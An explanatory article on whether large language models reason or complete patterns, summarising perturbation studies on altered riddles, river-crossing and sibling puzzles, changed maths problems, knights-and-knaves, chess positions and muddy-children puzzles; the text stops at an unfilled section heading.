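# Pattern completion and sustained reasoning in large language models, including under contradiction and value conflict

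## What do "pattern completion" and "reasoning" mean when said of a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding software picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer text. The computation for one token is called a single pass, and a paragraph of output takes a hundred or more passes.

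Researchers dispute whether language models reason, and part of the dispute is about what the terms mean. Pattern completion means producing an answer by recalling it, or by recognising the question as a known type, without deriving the answer from the case at hand. Sustained reasoning means deriving a conclusion through several steps, each using the results of earlier ones, and it can produce the same text as pattern completion.

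### From next-token prediction to reasoning models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to lower the average penalty. This objective has no term for truth or logic, but the text includes proofs, solved puzzles and people arguing with each other, and a model that captures the regularities in such text predicts it better.

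A pretrained model is still a poor problem solver, so developers train it further, as *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes. They first fine-tune it on step-by-step solutions written by people, so that it learns the format. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a second model that imitates human rankings or, in mathematics and programming, from a mechanical check such as running the code.

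The intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer is its chain of thought. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) expresses this as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and returns intermediate text T and an answer A. Every token of T becomes part of the input to all later passes, so later steps can use partial results. According to Quanta Magazine's essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), researchers found in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked for step-by-step thinking. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a long chain of thought without such prompting because developers have trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning.

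Many current models offer this as a setting called thinking mode, which users can switch off or turn up and down. The setting can matter as much as the choice of model. On *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 original problems from Meta, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) placed Google's Gemma 4 31B at −0.85 on their ability scale with thinking disabled and at +0.17 with thinking at medium. That is a gap of about one unit on a leaderboard that spans roughly three. A failure with thinking mode off is therefore weak evidence about how the same model performs with it on.

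### Recall, template matching and derivation

*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026), which uses puzzles about who knows what, argues that the usual choice between reasoning and memorising the answer is too coarse for newer models. A model can treat a new problem as a variant of a familiar type and apply that type's solution. Memorisation is then the limiting case, in which the model has seen that exact problem before.

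This gives three strategies, whereas the usual choice between pattern completion and reasoning allows only two. In recall, the model reproduces an answer or solution from training. In template matching, it classifies a problem as a known type and applies that type's solution, whether or not it fits. Both are pattern completion. In derivation, the model works out the answer from the particulars of the case, and when this takes several dependent steps, it is sustained inference.

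Pattern completion and reasoning are not sharply separate. Someone doing long division applies a memorised routine at every step and still derives the quotient. An answer counts as derived if it depends on the details that should determine it. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI planning researcher at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he puts between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

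You cannot tell from a correct answer which strategy produced it. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held in 1972 that correct output is only a first step towards understanding intelligent behaviour, since it reveals little about the process behind it.

Newell, Shaw and Simon were bolder in an earlier paper, *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), which described the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. They knew the standard objection that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". They argued that the program's success was still strong evidence for their theory, because the only rival that anyone had fully specified was exhaustive search, which would have taken hundreds or thousands of years.

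The experimenters could also control what the program had in memory, which let them see stored results replace search within a single program. Starting from the axioms of *Principia Mathematica* and storing each theorem once it was proved, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. It proved Theorem 2.12 in one step, in about ten seconds. When the experimenters erased the earlier theorems and set 2.12 again, the program failed. When they restored only Theorem 2.03, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes.

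Nobody has that control over a large language model. Its developers cannot erase the effects of every solved puzzle in its pretraining data and test it again, and recall could also explain much of what it gets right. Experimenters therefore change the problems they give the model rather than the model itself.

### The farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage

Most of these experiments test whether a model's answer changes in response to relevant changes in the input and stays the same under irrelevant ones. A perturbation is a controlled change of either kind.

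In the old river-crossing puzzle, a farmer must get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of the three. Without him there, the wolf will eat the goat, and the goat will eat the cabbage. How many crossings does he need?

Deriving the answer starts with what he can leave behind. Only the wolf and the cabbage are safe together, so he takes the goat first and comes back alone. He takes the wolf next (the cabbage would also work). He cannot leave the wolf with the goat, so he brings the goat back. He then leaves the goat, takes the cabbage over, returns alone and fetches the goat, for a total of seven crossings. Every move depends on where the previous ones left everybody, and the step that people tend to miss, bringing the goat back, follows from the prohibitions.

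The puzzle has the same structure if a zookeeper has to move a lynx, a rabbit and a tray of lettuce in a cable car that carries her and one of them, so the answer is still seven. But if the farmer's boat can hold him and all three at once, the answer is one.

| Version | Recall gives | Template matching gives | Derivation gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | seven | seven | seven |
| New names | nothing, or seven crossings with a goat in them | seven | seven |
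| Boat holds everything | seven | seven | one |

The original puzzle can't distinguish recall, template matching and derivation. The renamed version can expose recall if the question asks for the moves and not just the number. Only the version with the bigger boat can distinguish template matching from derivation, and this depends on how fine-grained the templates are. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) includes a version with a three-compartment boat and its one-trip solution. A model trained since then may have seen the altered puzzle and its answer, and may also have learned a template for river puzzles with the difficulty removed.

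Patel and colleagues use a less guessable variant. You weigh 60 kg and the raft carries 70. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each, the cabbage 1 kg, and there is also a dove of 1 kg which provides 5 kg of lift while you hold it. The answer is three: the goat alone fits exactly, and the wolf, cabbage and dove together come to 67 kg with you aboard. Four frontier models (Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark), each at its highest thinking level, averaged 0.796 out of 1. That figure includes partial credit for intermediate points, so it is not a success rate, but it is hard to square with models that simply print the textbook solution. (The River Crossing task in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* is a different puzzle.)

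A wrong answer on a changed problem can also have causes other than template matching. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) separates failures of analogy from failures of counting, a skill the altered problems also required. Similarly, a solver can get the raft problem wrong by adding up the weights incorrectly.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, puts the test in mathematical form. Let κ(· | x) be the model's probability distribution over next tokens in the context x, and let T be a set of changes that preserve the logic of x. The model is approximately invariant if, for every change t in T,

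TV(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε,

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A second condition deals with rules of inference. Whenever y follows from x by a rule such as modus ponens (from "if A then B" and "A", conclude "B"), the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ. Perfect reasoning would bring both ε and δ to zero.

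Both conditions are necessary. Gabay and colleagues found that a small model, Olmo 3-7B-Instruct, answered "No" to 99% of one set of puzzles. Its answers were almost invariant, but useless. The second condition rules out such a model, because different premises have different consequences. The first condition is too strict if taken literally, because in the zookeeper's puzzle "rabbit" should become probable where "goat" was. Experimenters usually get round this by comparing final answers.

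### Contradiction and value conflict

So far each puzzle has had one right answer. A contradiction is a set of statements that cannot all be true together, though any two of them might be. For example, if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, then Cal cannot be taller than Ann.

Patel and colleagues include a contradiction posed as a riddle. It is 11:37 in the morning on New Year's Day. You board a plane, fly for half an hour and get off, and it is 11:37 in the morning on 31 December. Where are you? The correct answer is that no such trip exists, because the clock should read about 12:07. Crossing the International Date Line would explain only the change of date, but a great deal of familiar text links puzzles like this to the Date Line. The four models named above, at the same settings, averaged 0.675. They readily identified the Date Line and proposed routes, but tended to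 miss the half hour.

A text can also conflict with a fact it doesn't state. In another *GIM* problem, the solver is given a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead and must say where and when a meeting took place. To notice the conflict, the solver has to know that the United States introduced ZIP codes in 1963. The four models averaged only 0.482 on this problem.

Contradictions make template matching harder because each part of the problem has its own familiar continuation. Careless derivation can also fail, because someone who reasons validly from Ann and Ben to Cal and stops there reaches a conclusion that contradicts the third statement. The solver has to consider all the premises together and be ready to report that they conflict.

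A value conflict is a choice in which every option gives up something that matters, morally or practically. Suppose a patient tells her doctor about a hereditary heart condition, which her brother may also have, and asks the doctor to tell no one. The doctor's beliefs can all be true at once, so there is no contradiction, but any choice will fail either the patient or her brother. Much has been written in defense of both medical confidentiality and the duty to warn, so a system that completes patterns has good material for either verdict. The wording of the question may determine which one it produces.

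The test of changing the problem still applies. The verdict should stay the same if only the doctor's name changes, but making the condition treatable when caught early should carry at least some weight. Because people disagree about which facts matter morally and how much, it is far easier for an experimenter to show that a model's verdicts are inconsistent than that they are wrong.

### Process or performance

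Definitions of reasoning only partly separate it from pattern completion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a survey, defines reasoning as "the process of drawing conclusions based on available information", which seems to include template matching. Højer starts from a stricter definition, thinking about something logically and systematically, and concludes that language models do not reason.

Højer argues that a language model is a Markov process, meaning that its next state depends only on its present state, here the text in the context window. Training fits this process to the statistics of a corpus and does nothing to enforce logical consistency. Output that looks logical reflects regularities in the data, and Højer prefers to call the process inference, in the statistician's sense. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes a similar argument about abduction, the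 step from an observation to its likeliest explanation. Models often follow "smoke" with "fire" because the words occur together in their training text, and the result resembles an explanation because the models learned from explanations that people wrote.

The Markov part of Højer's argument does not show that language models can't reason. Any computer with finite memory moves from state to state in this way, including the one that ran the Logic Theorist, so if this ruled out reasoning, no program anyone could run would be able to reason. The claim about training is stronger. If nothing requires a model to be consistent, it may well be inconsistent, but experiments are needed to find out how often.

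Kempt and Lavie, by contrast, argue that a model that writes out steps, tests them and corrects its own errors is doing one of the things people do when they reason. They concede that models lack grounding in the world and that their reasoning is brittle, but they think the useful comparison is with human-level performance, whatever the mechanism. This is close to how researchers work in practice. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), they often judge reasoning operationally, for instance by whether a model sustains a coherent chain of inference or revises a conclusion under new evidence.

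If reasoning depends on the process that produces an answer, someone has to observe that process. A model's chain of thought is doubtful evidence of it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that the chain of thought "isn't necessarily faithful" to what goes on inside the model. If reasoning depends only on performance, a lookup table of a test's questions and answers would count as a reasoner. Performance therefore has to mean reliable performance on new cases, and someone has to establish that the cases are new. This is why people who disagree about what "reasoning" means run much the same experiments.

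They also disagree about how much it matters whether models reason. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to talk about what the models can do. Mitchell wants models to get the right answer for the right reason, "so you can trust these things", including in fields where nobody can check the result mechanically. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Experiments can test Linzen's criterion most directly. For a proof or a piece of code, a checker can make up for some unreliability in the model. The doctor with the worried patient has no checker, so much of the available evidence will be how consistent the advice is from one case to the next.

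## What happens to accuracy when a familiar problem is changed?

Recent models usually still solve a familiar problem when its names, numbers or setting change. They do much worse when a small edit makes the familiar solution wrong, although several of the most striking results come from tests with thinking mode off or at its minimum. It is also hard to tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from template matching, because the edited problem may be harder than the original or may look like a misprint of it.

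### Riddles without the trick

One riddle is how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The traditional answer is that Friday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday comes three days after Friday. Fascendini and colleagues made 30 pairs like this one by taking riddles from the internet and changing a few words in each so that a plain reading gave the answer. They otherwise kept the phrasing and length the same.

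The researchers asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each, and requested one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-397B. They report that none of the models ran in thinking mode.

The nine models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, and every model did worse on the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model gave a trick answer where a literal one was correct. The models adapted somewhat, giving trick answers to 82.7% of the originals and 49.7% of the altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted best, with 91% accuracy across both kinds of riddle. The other eight each gave trick answers to more than a third of the altered riddles.

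People showed the opposite pattern. A hundred adults each answered six of the questions on paper, and got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles right. Their commonest mistake on the originals was to take the question literally. (All these figures come from a lenient marking scheme, which accepts any answer that validly resolves the question. Under the stricter scheme that the researchers had registered in advance, people scored 36.7% and 77.4%.)

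Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of an original and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and those that reproduced more also solved more of the originals. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). From a starting chance of 50%, those ratios correspond to about 59% for the original and 43% for the altered version.

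The study's best evidence is that knowing the original problem hurts a model's accuracy on the altered version. A model that was merely weak, or careless with short questions, would do badly on both versions. This effect is hard to explain unless the model is giving the answer it remembers, or at least the same kind of answer.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The researchers excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, but there were only 8 of these in 600. Nearly all the participants were therefore new to the riddles, whereas the models' training data probably included most of them. The human scores show that the altered riddles are easy for people who don't know the originals, but not how well riddle enthusiasts would do.

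### New numbers in the same problem

Wu and colleagues (2023) gave language models familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules, such as addition in base nine, and accuracy fell. Accuracy also fell when Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a much simpler problem: if Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. It is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, and the number of brothers is irrelevant. The researchers varied both numbers, keeping them at seven or below, and asked each version at least 30 times.

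GPT-4 answered one version of the problem correctly nearly every time and another almost never. It averaged 48% across all versions, compared with 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 59% for GPT-4o, while most other models scored well below 40%. Asking the models to think carefully did not eliminate the differences in accuracy between versions.

To test whether the models had trouble parsing the sentence or handling family relations, the researchers kept the opening sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original and also requires counting Alice. The models did well on all three, and the swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. So they could do the arithmetic and identify Alice as a girl, but could not reliably combine the two when asked how many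 sisters her brother has.

Reasoning models did better, though not uniformly. The researchers tested them on variants including one about male and female friends, to avoid versions that might have leaked into training data. On the friends variant, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, but their accuracy still varied widely between versions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 0.3%, although it scored 94.3% on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini stayed above 70% across the friends problem and two harder variants, with little variation.

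Exposure to a problem can hide this kind of weakness. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet after the researchers released the Alice problem in May 2024. The model solved the problem almost every time, even with Bob in Alice's place, but its accuracy collapsed on an unreleased variant with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues then reproduced this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near perfect on most versions, but it still did badly on the unreleased variant. Leakage of the problem into Claude's training data could therefore explain its scores, though the experiment doesn't show that this happened.

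These problems are all similar, with four to six sets of numbers each, so they are weak evidence of how often models fail in general. They do show that a model can reliably solve one version of a problem and still fail on another that differs only in its numbers.

### When the old method no longer works

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve annotators each helped write new versions of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection drawn from American high-school competitions. Each problem has two new versions. The simple version has a different answer but can be solved with the original method. The hard version looks almost as similar to the original problem, but that method no longer works.

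In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible trios, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the task is to find the chance that the first and second speakers are neighbours and that the second and third are too. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the person in the middle must also speak second. Only 2 of the 6 possible orders satisfy this, so the answer drops to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of its wrong answers, it noted that the three must sit together but did not account for the order, and answered 1/12.

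Every model wrote out its working before answering, and none could run code. These are six of the eighteen:

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

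The three reasoning models scored highest, losing almost no accuracy on simple changes and roughly 14 to 16 percentage points on hard ones. MetaMath 13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, is an example of plain recall. After a simple change, its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the public training half of MATH, but went from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the test half.

For the stronger models, recall in that sense is rare. Huang and colleagues compared the text of the responses and found hardly any in which a model repeated its old solution. More often, the model wrote a new solution to the old problem. For example, one original problem asked for all integers that satisfy an equation, while its hard version changed the equation and asked for only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation but listed several values, as if answering the original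 question. After reading 20 errors from each model, the researchers attributed roughly 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation, though the samples are too small for precise estimates.

They also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model when the changes were simple. When the changes were hard, it fixed many errors but caused nearly as many new ones, so most models gained less than five points. The models often used the supplied solution as a template without checking that it fitted the changed problem.

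Accuracy also drops when much easier problems are changed. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed one phrase in elementary-school problems and found that even reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could lose 60% of their performance.

### A score for memorisation

All these studies compare accuracy on two sets of problems. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead took each puzzle a model had solved, changed it slightly, and tested whether the model could still solve it. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which.

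Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knaves. Ben can't be a knight, because a knight would not call himself a knave. So he is a knave, his statement is false, and Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says that at least one of them is a knave, he can't be a knave, because his statement would then be true and knaves never tell the truth. So Ben is a knight and Ann is a knave. The puzzles look nearly identical and take the same kind of reasoning, but the answers are reversed. Xie and colleagues wrote a program that makes such changes and computes the new solution.

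Their memorisation score is

accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 puzzles out of 100 and then solves 45 of those 90 in altered form, it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. A model that solves nothing scores zero, so a low score is evidence of reasoning only if accuracy is high.

A solver that memorises nothing will still get a positive score if it sometimes makes mistakes. If it has the same independent chance p of solving each puzzle, changed or not, its expected score with one change per puzzle is p(1 − p). That is 0.16 for a solver that is right 80% of the time, and it never exceeds 0.25. A small score is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, but a score well above 0.25 needs another explanation.

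Xie and colleagues found such scores after training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. The score reached about 0.5 on the training puzzles with eight characters. Rewording a puzzle reduced accuracy less than changing what a character said, with one exception. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero and Llama 3's score rose to about 0.8. The model apparently still treated knights as honest.

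These models had memorised answers, but they had also learned to solve new puzzles. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes, even when the training data contained answers without working. As training went on, the memorisation score rose, while the share of solved puzzles that the models failed after a change fell. Both can happen at once because the score is accuracy multiplied by that share. For example, a model that solves 30% of its training puzzles and fails nine-tenths of those after a change scores 0.27. If it later solves 95% and fails half of those after a change, it scores 0.475, though it has become more consistent. A high score shows that a model has memorised many answers, but it doesn't measure how well the model can reason about puzzles it has never seen.

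### Chess positions from familiar to random

Chess gives experimenters a way to grade unfamiliarity. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data of the large models, but a position that has come up in a thousand master games is almost certainly in it, and a random scatter of pieces almost certainly isn't. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions:

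- Familiar positions each appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Intermediate positions come from ten random legal moves by each side, starting from the normal set-up, and do not appear in the database.
- Random positions have both kings and up to ten more pieces a side on random squares, within the rules on what counts as a valid position.

The model received the position as a line of text and had to name the strongest move. A chess engine, Stockfish, then measured how much the move lost in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), up to a maximum of 1,000. A move that loses less than 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses far more than 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000.

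Two recent models, each at its lowest reasoning setting, produced these results:

| | Familiar | Intermediate | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-5 at minimal effort followed the same pattern, and at least 70% of its moves in random positions were illegal. Even counting only its legal moves, GPT-5 played random positions no better than a program that picks legal moves at random. In familiar positions, it beat that program by a factor of about four.

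Pleiss and colleagues summarise the gap with a generalisation ratio, the average loss on unfamiliar positions divided by the average loss on familiar ones. A player who does equally well on both has a ratio of 1. GPT-5 at minimal effort had a ratio of about 16 for random versus familiar positions.

At moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5's loss fell by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in intermediate ones and 65% in random ones. It wrote about 17,000 tokens on average for a random position and 3,400 for a familiar one. Even so, the ratio of loss in random positions to loss in familiar ones rose to about 25, and Pleiss and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought mainly amplifies memorisation.

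That conclusion relies too heavily on the ratio. The published percentages imply that GPT-5's average loss fell from roughly 850 to 299 centipawns a move in random positions, and from roughly 50 to 12 in familiar ones. Reasoning therefore reduced its loss by around 550 centipawns a move in positions unlike anything in its training data. The ratio got worse because its denominator, the loss in familiar positions, had become so small. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised program that learned by playing against itself, averaged 3.9 on its best set and 53.7 on its worst, a factor of about 14, without playing any illegal moves. Some of the gap must come from random positions being hard to play well.

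Pleiss and colleagues accept that move quality also depends on how difficult the position is, so they put more weight on illegal moves. A bishop moves the same way in every position, so a player who knows the rules should not break them more often because the board looks strange. This argument is good but needs two qualifications. First, the researchers also counted malformed answers as illegal, and for Claude Opus 4.6 these made up 14.4% of all its answers, or nearly half of its illegal moves. Second, the rules are harder to follow in some positions. A random board can leave the king in check, which makes most moves illegal, whereas this rarely happens in the opening. Neither point comes close to explaining Gemini's rise from one illegal move in 500 to more than one in two. At minimal effort, the models' ability to apply the rules clearly depends on how familiar the position is.

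### New stories and new structures

In chess, positions get harder as they become less familiar. Gabay and colleagues varied two kinds of change independently to separate their effects. Their puzzles are based on the Muddy Children puzzle, in which some children have mud on their foreheads and each child can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks in rounds whether each child knows if they are muddy.

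Suppose three children are muddy and the father announces that at least one is. Each muddy child sees two muddy foreheads and wonders whether there is a third. If there were only two, each of those two would see one muddy child who stayed silent in round one, and both would know in round two. Nobody speaks up in round two, so all three muddy children know in round three. In general, if k children are muddy and the father announces that at least q are, the muddy children know in round k − q + 1 and the clean ones know a round later. A solver who has learned this formula only has to count the muddy children to get the answer.

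Gabay and colleagues varied the puzzle's story without changing its logic, using three well-known stories and four that they made up. In one of the new stories, gymnasts learn which of their rivals have reached a final but not whether they have themselves. The researchers also changed the logic within the same stories by letting each character see only a random selection of the others. The formula then fails, so the solver has to consider every possible arrangement and rule out those that don't fit the answers in each round. This is tedious but feasible, because at least eight of the ten characters carry the mark in these puzzles, which leaves 56 arrangements at the start.

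There were 1,400 puzzles, 100 for each story and kind of visibility. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines the accuracy of the "yes" and "no" answers and is 1 for a perfect solver. Scores can fall well below one half because the models could also answer "I don't know", which was always wrong in the round the question was about.

| Model | Known story, full view | New story, full view | Known story, random view | New story, random view |
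|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story did not affect the larger models' accuracy on full-view puzzles, but accuracy dropped sharply for all of them when the views were random. Part of that drop must be due to difficulty, since going through 56 arrangements is more work than doing a subtraction. The researchers reply that the procedure is the same in both cases if you work from first principles. That is true, but a good reasoner could also work out the shortcut for the full-view puzzles without having seen it before.

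The two right-hand columns avoid this problem because their puzzles are logically identical. GPT-5 scored 0.56 with new stories and 0.34 with well-known ones, so a story that was probably in its training data lowered its score. Familiarity with the original also lowered accuracy on the riddles. GPT-5-nano did better with the well-known stories, which suggests that it depended on them. Gabay and colleagues treat the story as making no real difference for Qwen and Gemini.

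The table excludes five other models because they did no better than chance on the original Muddy Children, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 46%. The prompt's format puts the answer on the first line and the explanation after it, so a model with thinking mode off has to answer before writing any reasoning.

### Why models can survive new wording and still fail

These findings seem to conflict. GPT-4 went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong when the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters changed, but GPT-5 had no trouble when gymnasts replaced the children in the muddy children puzzle. Improvements in models explain some of the difference. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues reported that models lost between 58% and 80% of their accuracy on MATH problems when the numbers changed. A year later, Huang and colleagues tested mostly newer models on similar changes and found no drop nearly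 that large.

How well a model handles a changed problem depends on what its template contains. If it has learned a puzzle as a particular string of words, it will fail when the wording changes. If it has learned something closer to "k − q + 1, whatever the story", it can handle gymnasts as easily as children. That ability is useful for most practical purposes, but it is still template matching, and it fails when the formula no longer applies. Distinguishing it from reasoning requires a problem that the template doesn't fit, such as the one with the farmer's bigger boat.

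The template can also be broader than one famous problem. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests whether models can judge the effects of policies, including cases where the real effect was surprising. Citation counts had no detectable effect on accuracy (odds ratio 1.08, p = 0.84), whereas models that were looking up results should do best on the most widely cited studies. In one famous experiment, day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. The models got this case right only 39% of the time, and seem to have fallen back on the common-sense idea that fines deter people. Whether a result agreed with intuition did predict accuracy. Asking for a chain of thought multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 in intuitive cases, but by less than 5 in counter-intuitive ones.

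Relying on memory is also sometimes legitimate. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, tested how well GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 understood characters in stories, and found that accuracy dropped by up to 45.2% when they restricted the models' use of verbatim recall. The models evidently used remembered text, but human readers also draw on what they remember of a book, so such a drop does not show that the models failed to reason about the rest.

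### Harder problems and suspected misprints

MATH-Perturb's hard versions are harder than the original problems by design, as Huang and colleagues say, so difficulty could explain some or all of the drop in accuracy. o1-mini missed 21.5% of the hard versions. If 40% of those errors came from memorisation, as the sample of 20 suggests, removing them would raise its accuracy by about 9 points, to 87%. That would recover a little over half of the 16-point loss, and the rest would be due to difficulty. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but it would be surprising if either cause explained the whole loss.

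Difficulty explains other results less well. The altered riddles are easier than the originals for people who know neither. The Alice problem takes the same single addition whatever the numbers are. GPT-5's trouble with well-known stories under random views can't be due to difficulty, because the logic was the same in both columns.

The other rival explanation, which is more charitable to the models, is that they answer the question the user probably meant. Someone who types the cowboy riddle with "Monday" at the end may well have misremembered it and want the usual answer, that the horse is called Friday. A model that corrects the question without saying so is still completing a pattern, but it may be doing what most users would like. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that it is reasonable to expect a trick because nearly every question in the form of a riddle has one.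 They answer that the models still failed to check whether this question did.

The riddle data can't show whether models are repairing suspected misprints. If they are, they should do it most often for the riddles they know best, which would also produce the odds ratio of 0.76. The human results don't resolve this, because people who had never encountered the original had no reason to suspect a misprint. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that the wording is deliberate, but Fascendini and colleagues gave no such instruction.

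Misprint repair probably explains some of the riddle errors, but few of the errors in other experiments. Xie and colleagues told the models outright that knights lie, so no reader would take the new rule for a slip. (This was a severe test, because those models had just trained on many puzzles in which knights told the truth.) A random chess position has no famous original to restore, and hardly anyone would suppose that a question about the order of speakers at the round table was meant to be about something else.

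### Newer models with thinking mode on

Most of this evidence comes from 2024 and 2025 reasoning models or from later models that used little reasoning. Few tests cover 2026 models with thinking mode on. In one of them, Patel and colleagues' raft problem with the dove, four frontier models did much better than the riddle results would suggest, but this is a single problem.

*Reveree* (2026) tests agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with software tools. The tasks come from hacking competitions, where the agent has to work out what a compiled program does and find a hidden string called a flag. The researchers took the tasks that each agent had solved, changed only the task's name or paraphrased its description, and ran them again. On tasks from picoCTF, a competition for students, Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5 lost at most 5 points. On other tasks the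 losses were larger:

| Agent | New name | Paraphrased description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Codex | 18.8 points | 12.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 30.0 points | 25.0 points |

The program stayed the same, so an agent that derived the flag from it should have done just as well. But the small losses on picoCTF don't prove that models analysed the programs, because they could produce some of the flags from the description alone.

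The larger losses are also less certain than they look. Each agent started from 100% because the researchers reran only tasks it had already solved. Agents do not solve the same task every time, so some reruns would have failed even if the tasks had not been changed. The percentages are also consistent with sets as small as 13, 16 and 20 tasks, and if the sets were that small, Claude's loss is a single failure. Rerunning the unchanged tasks would show how much of the loss is due to chance.

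## How much can a model infer before it writes anything down?

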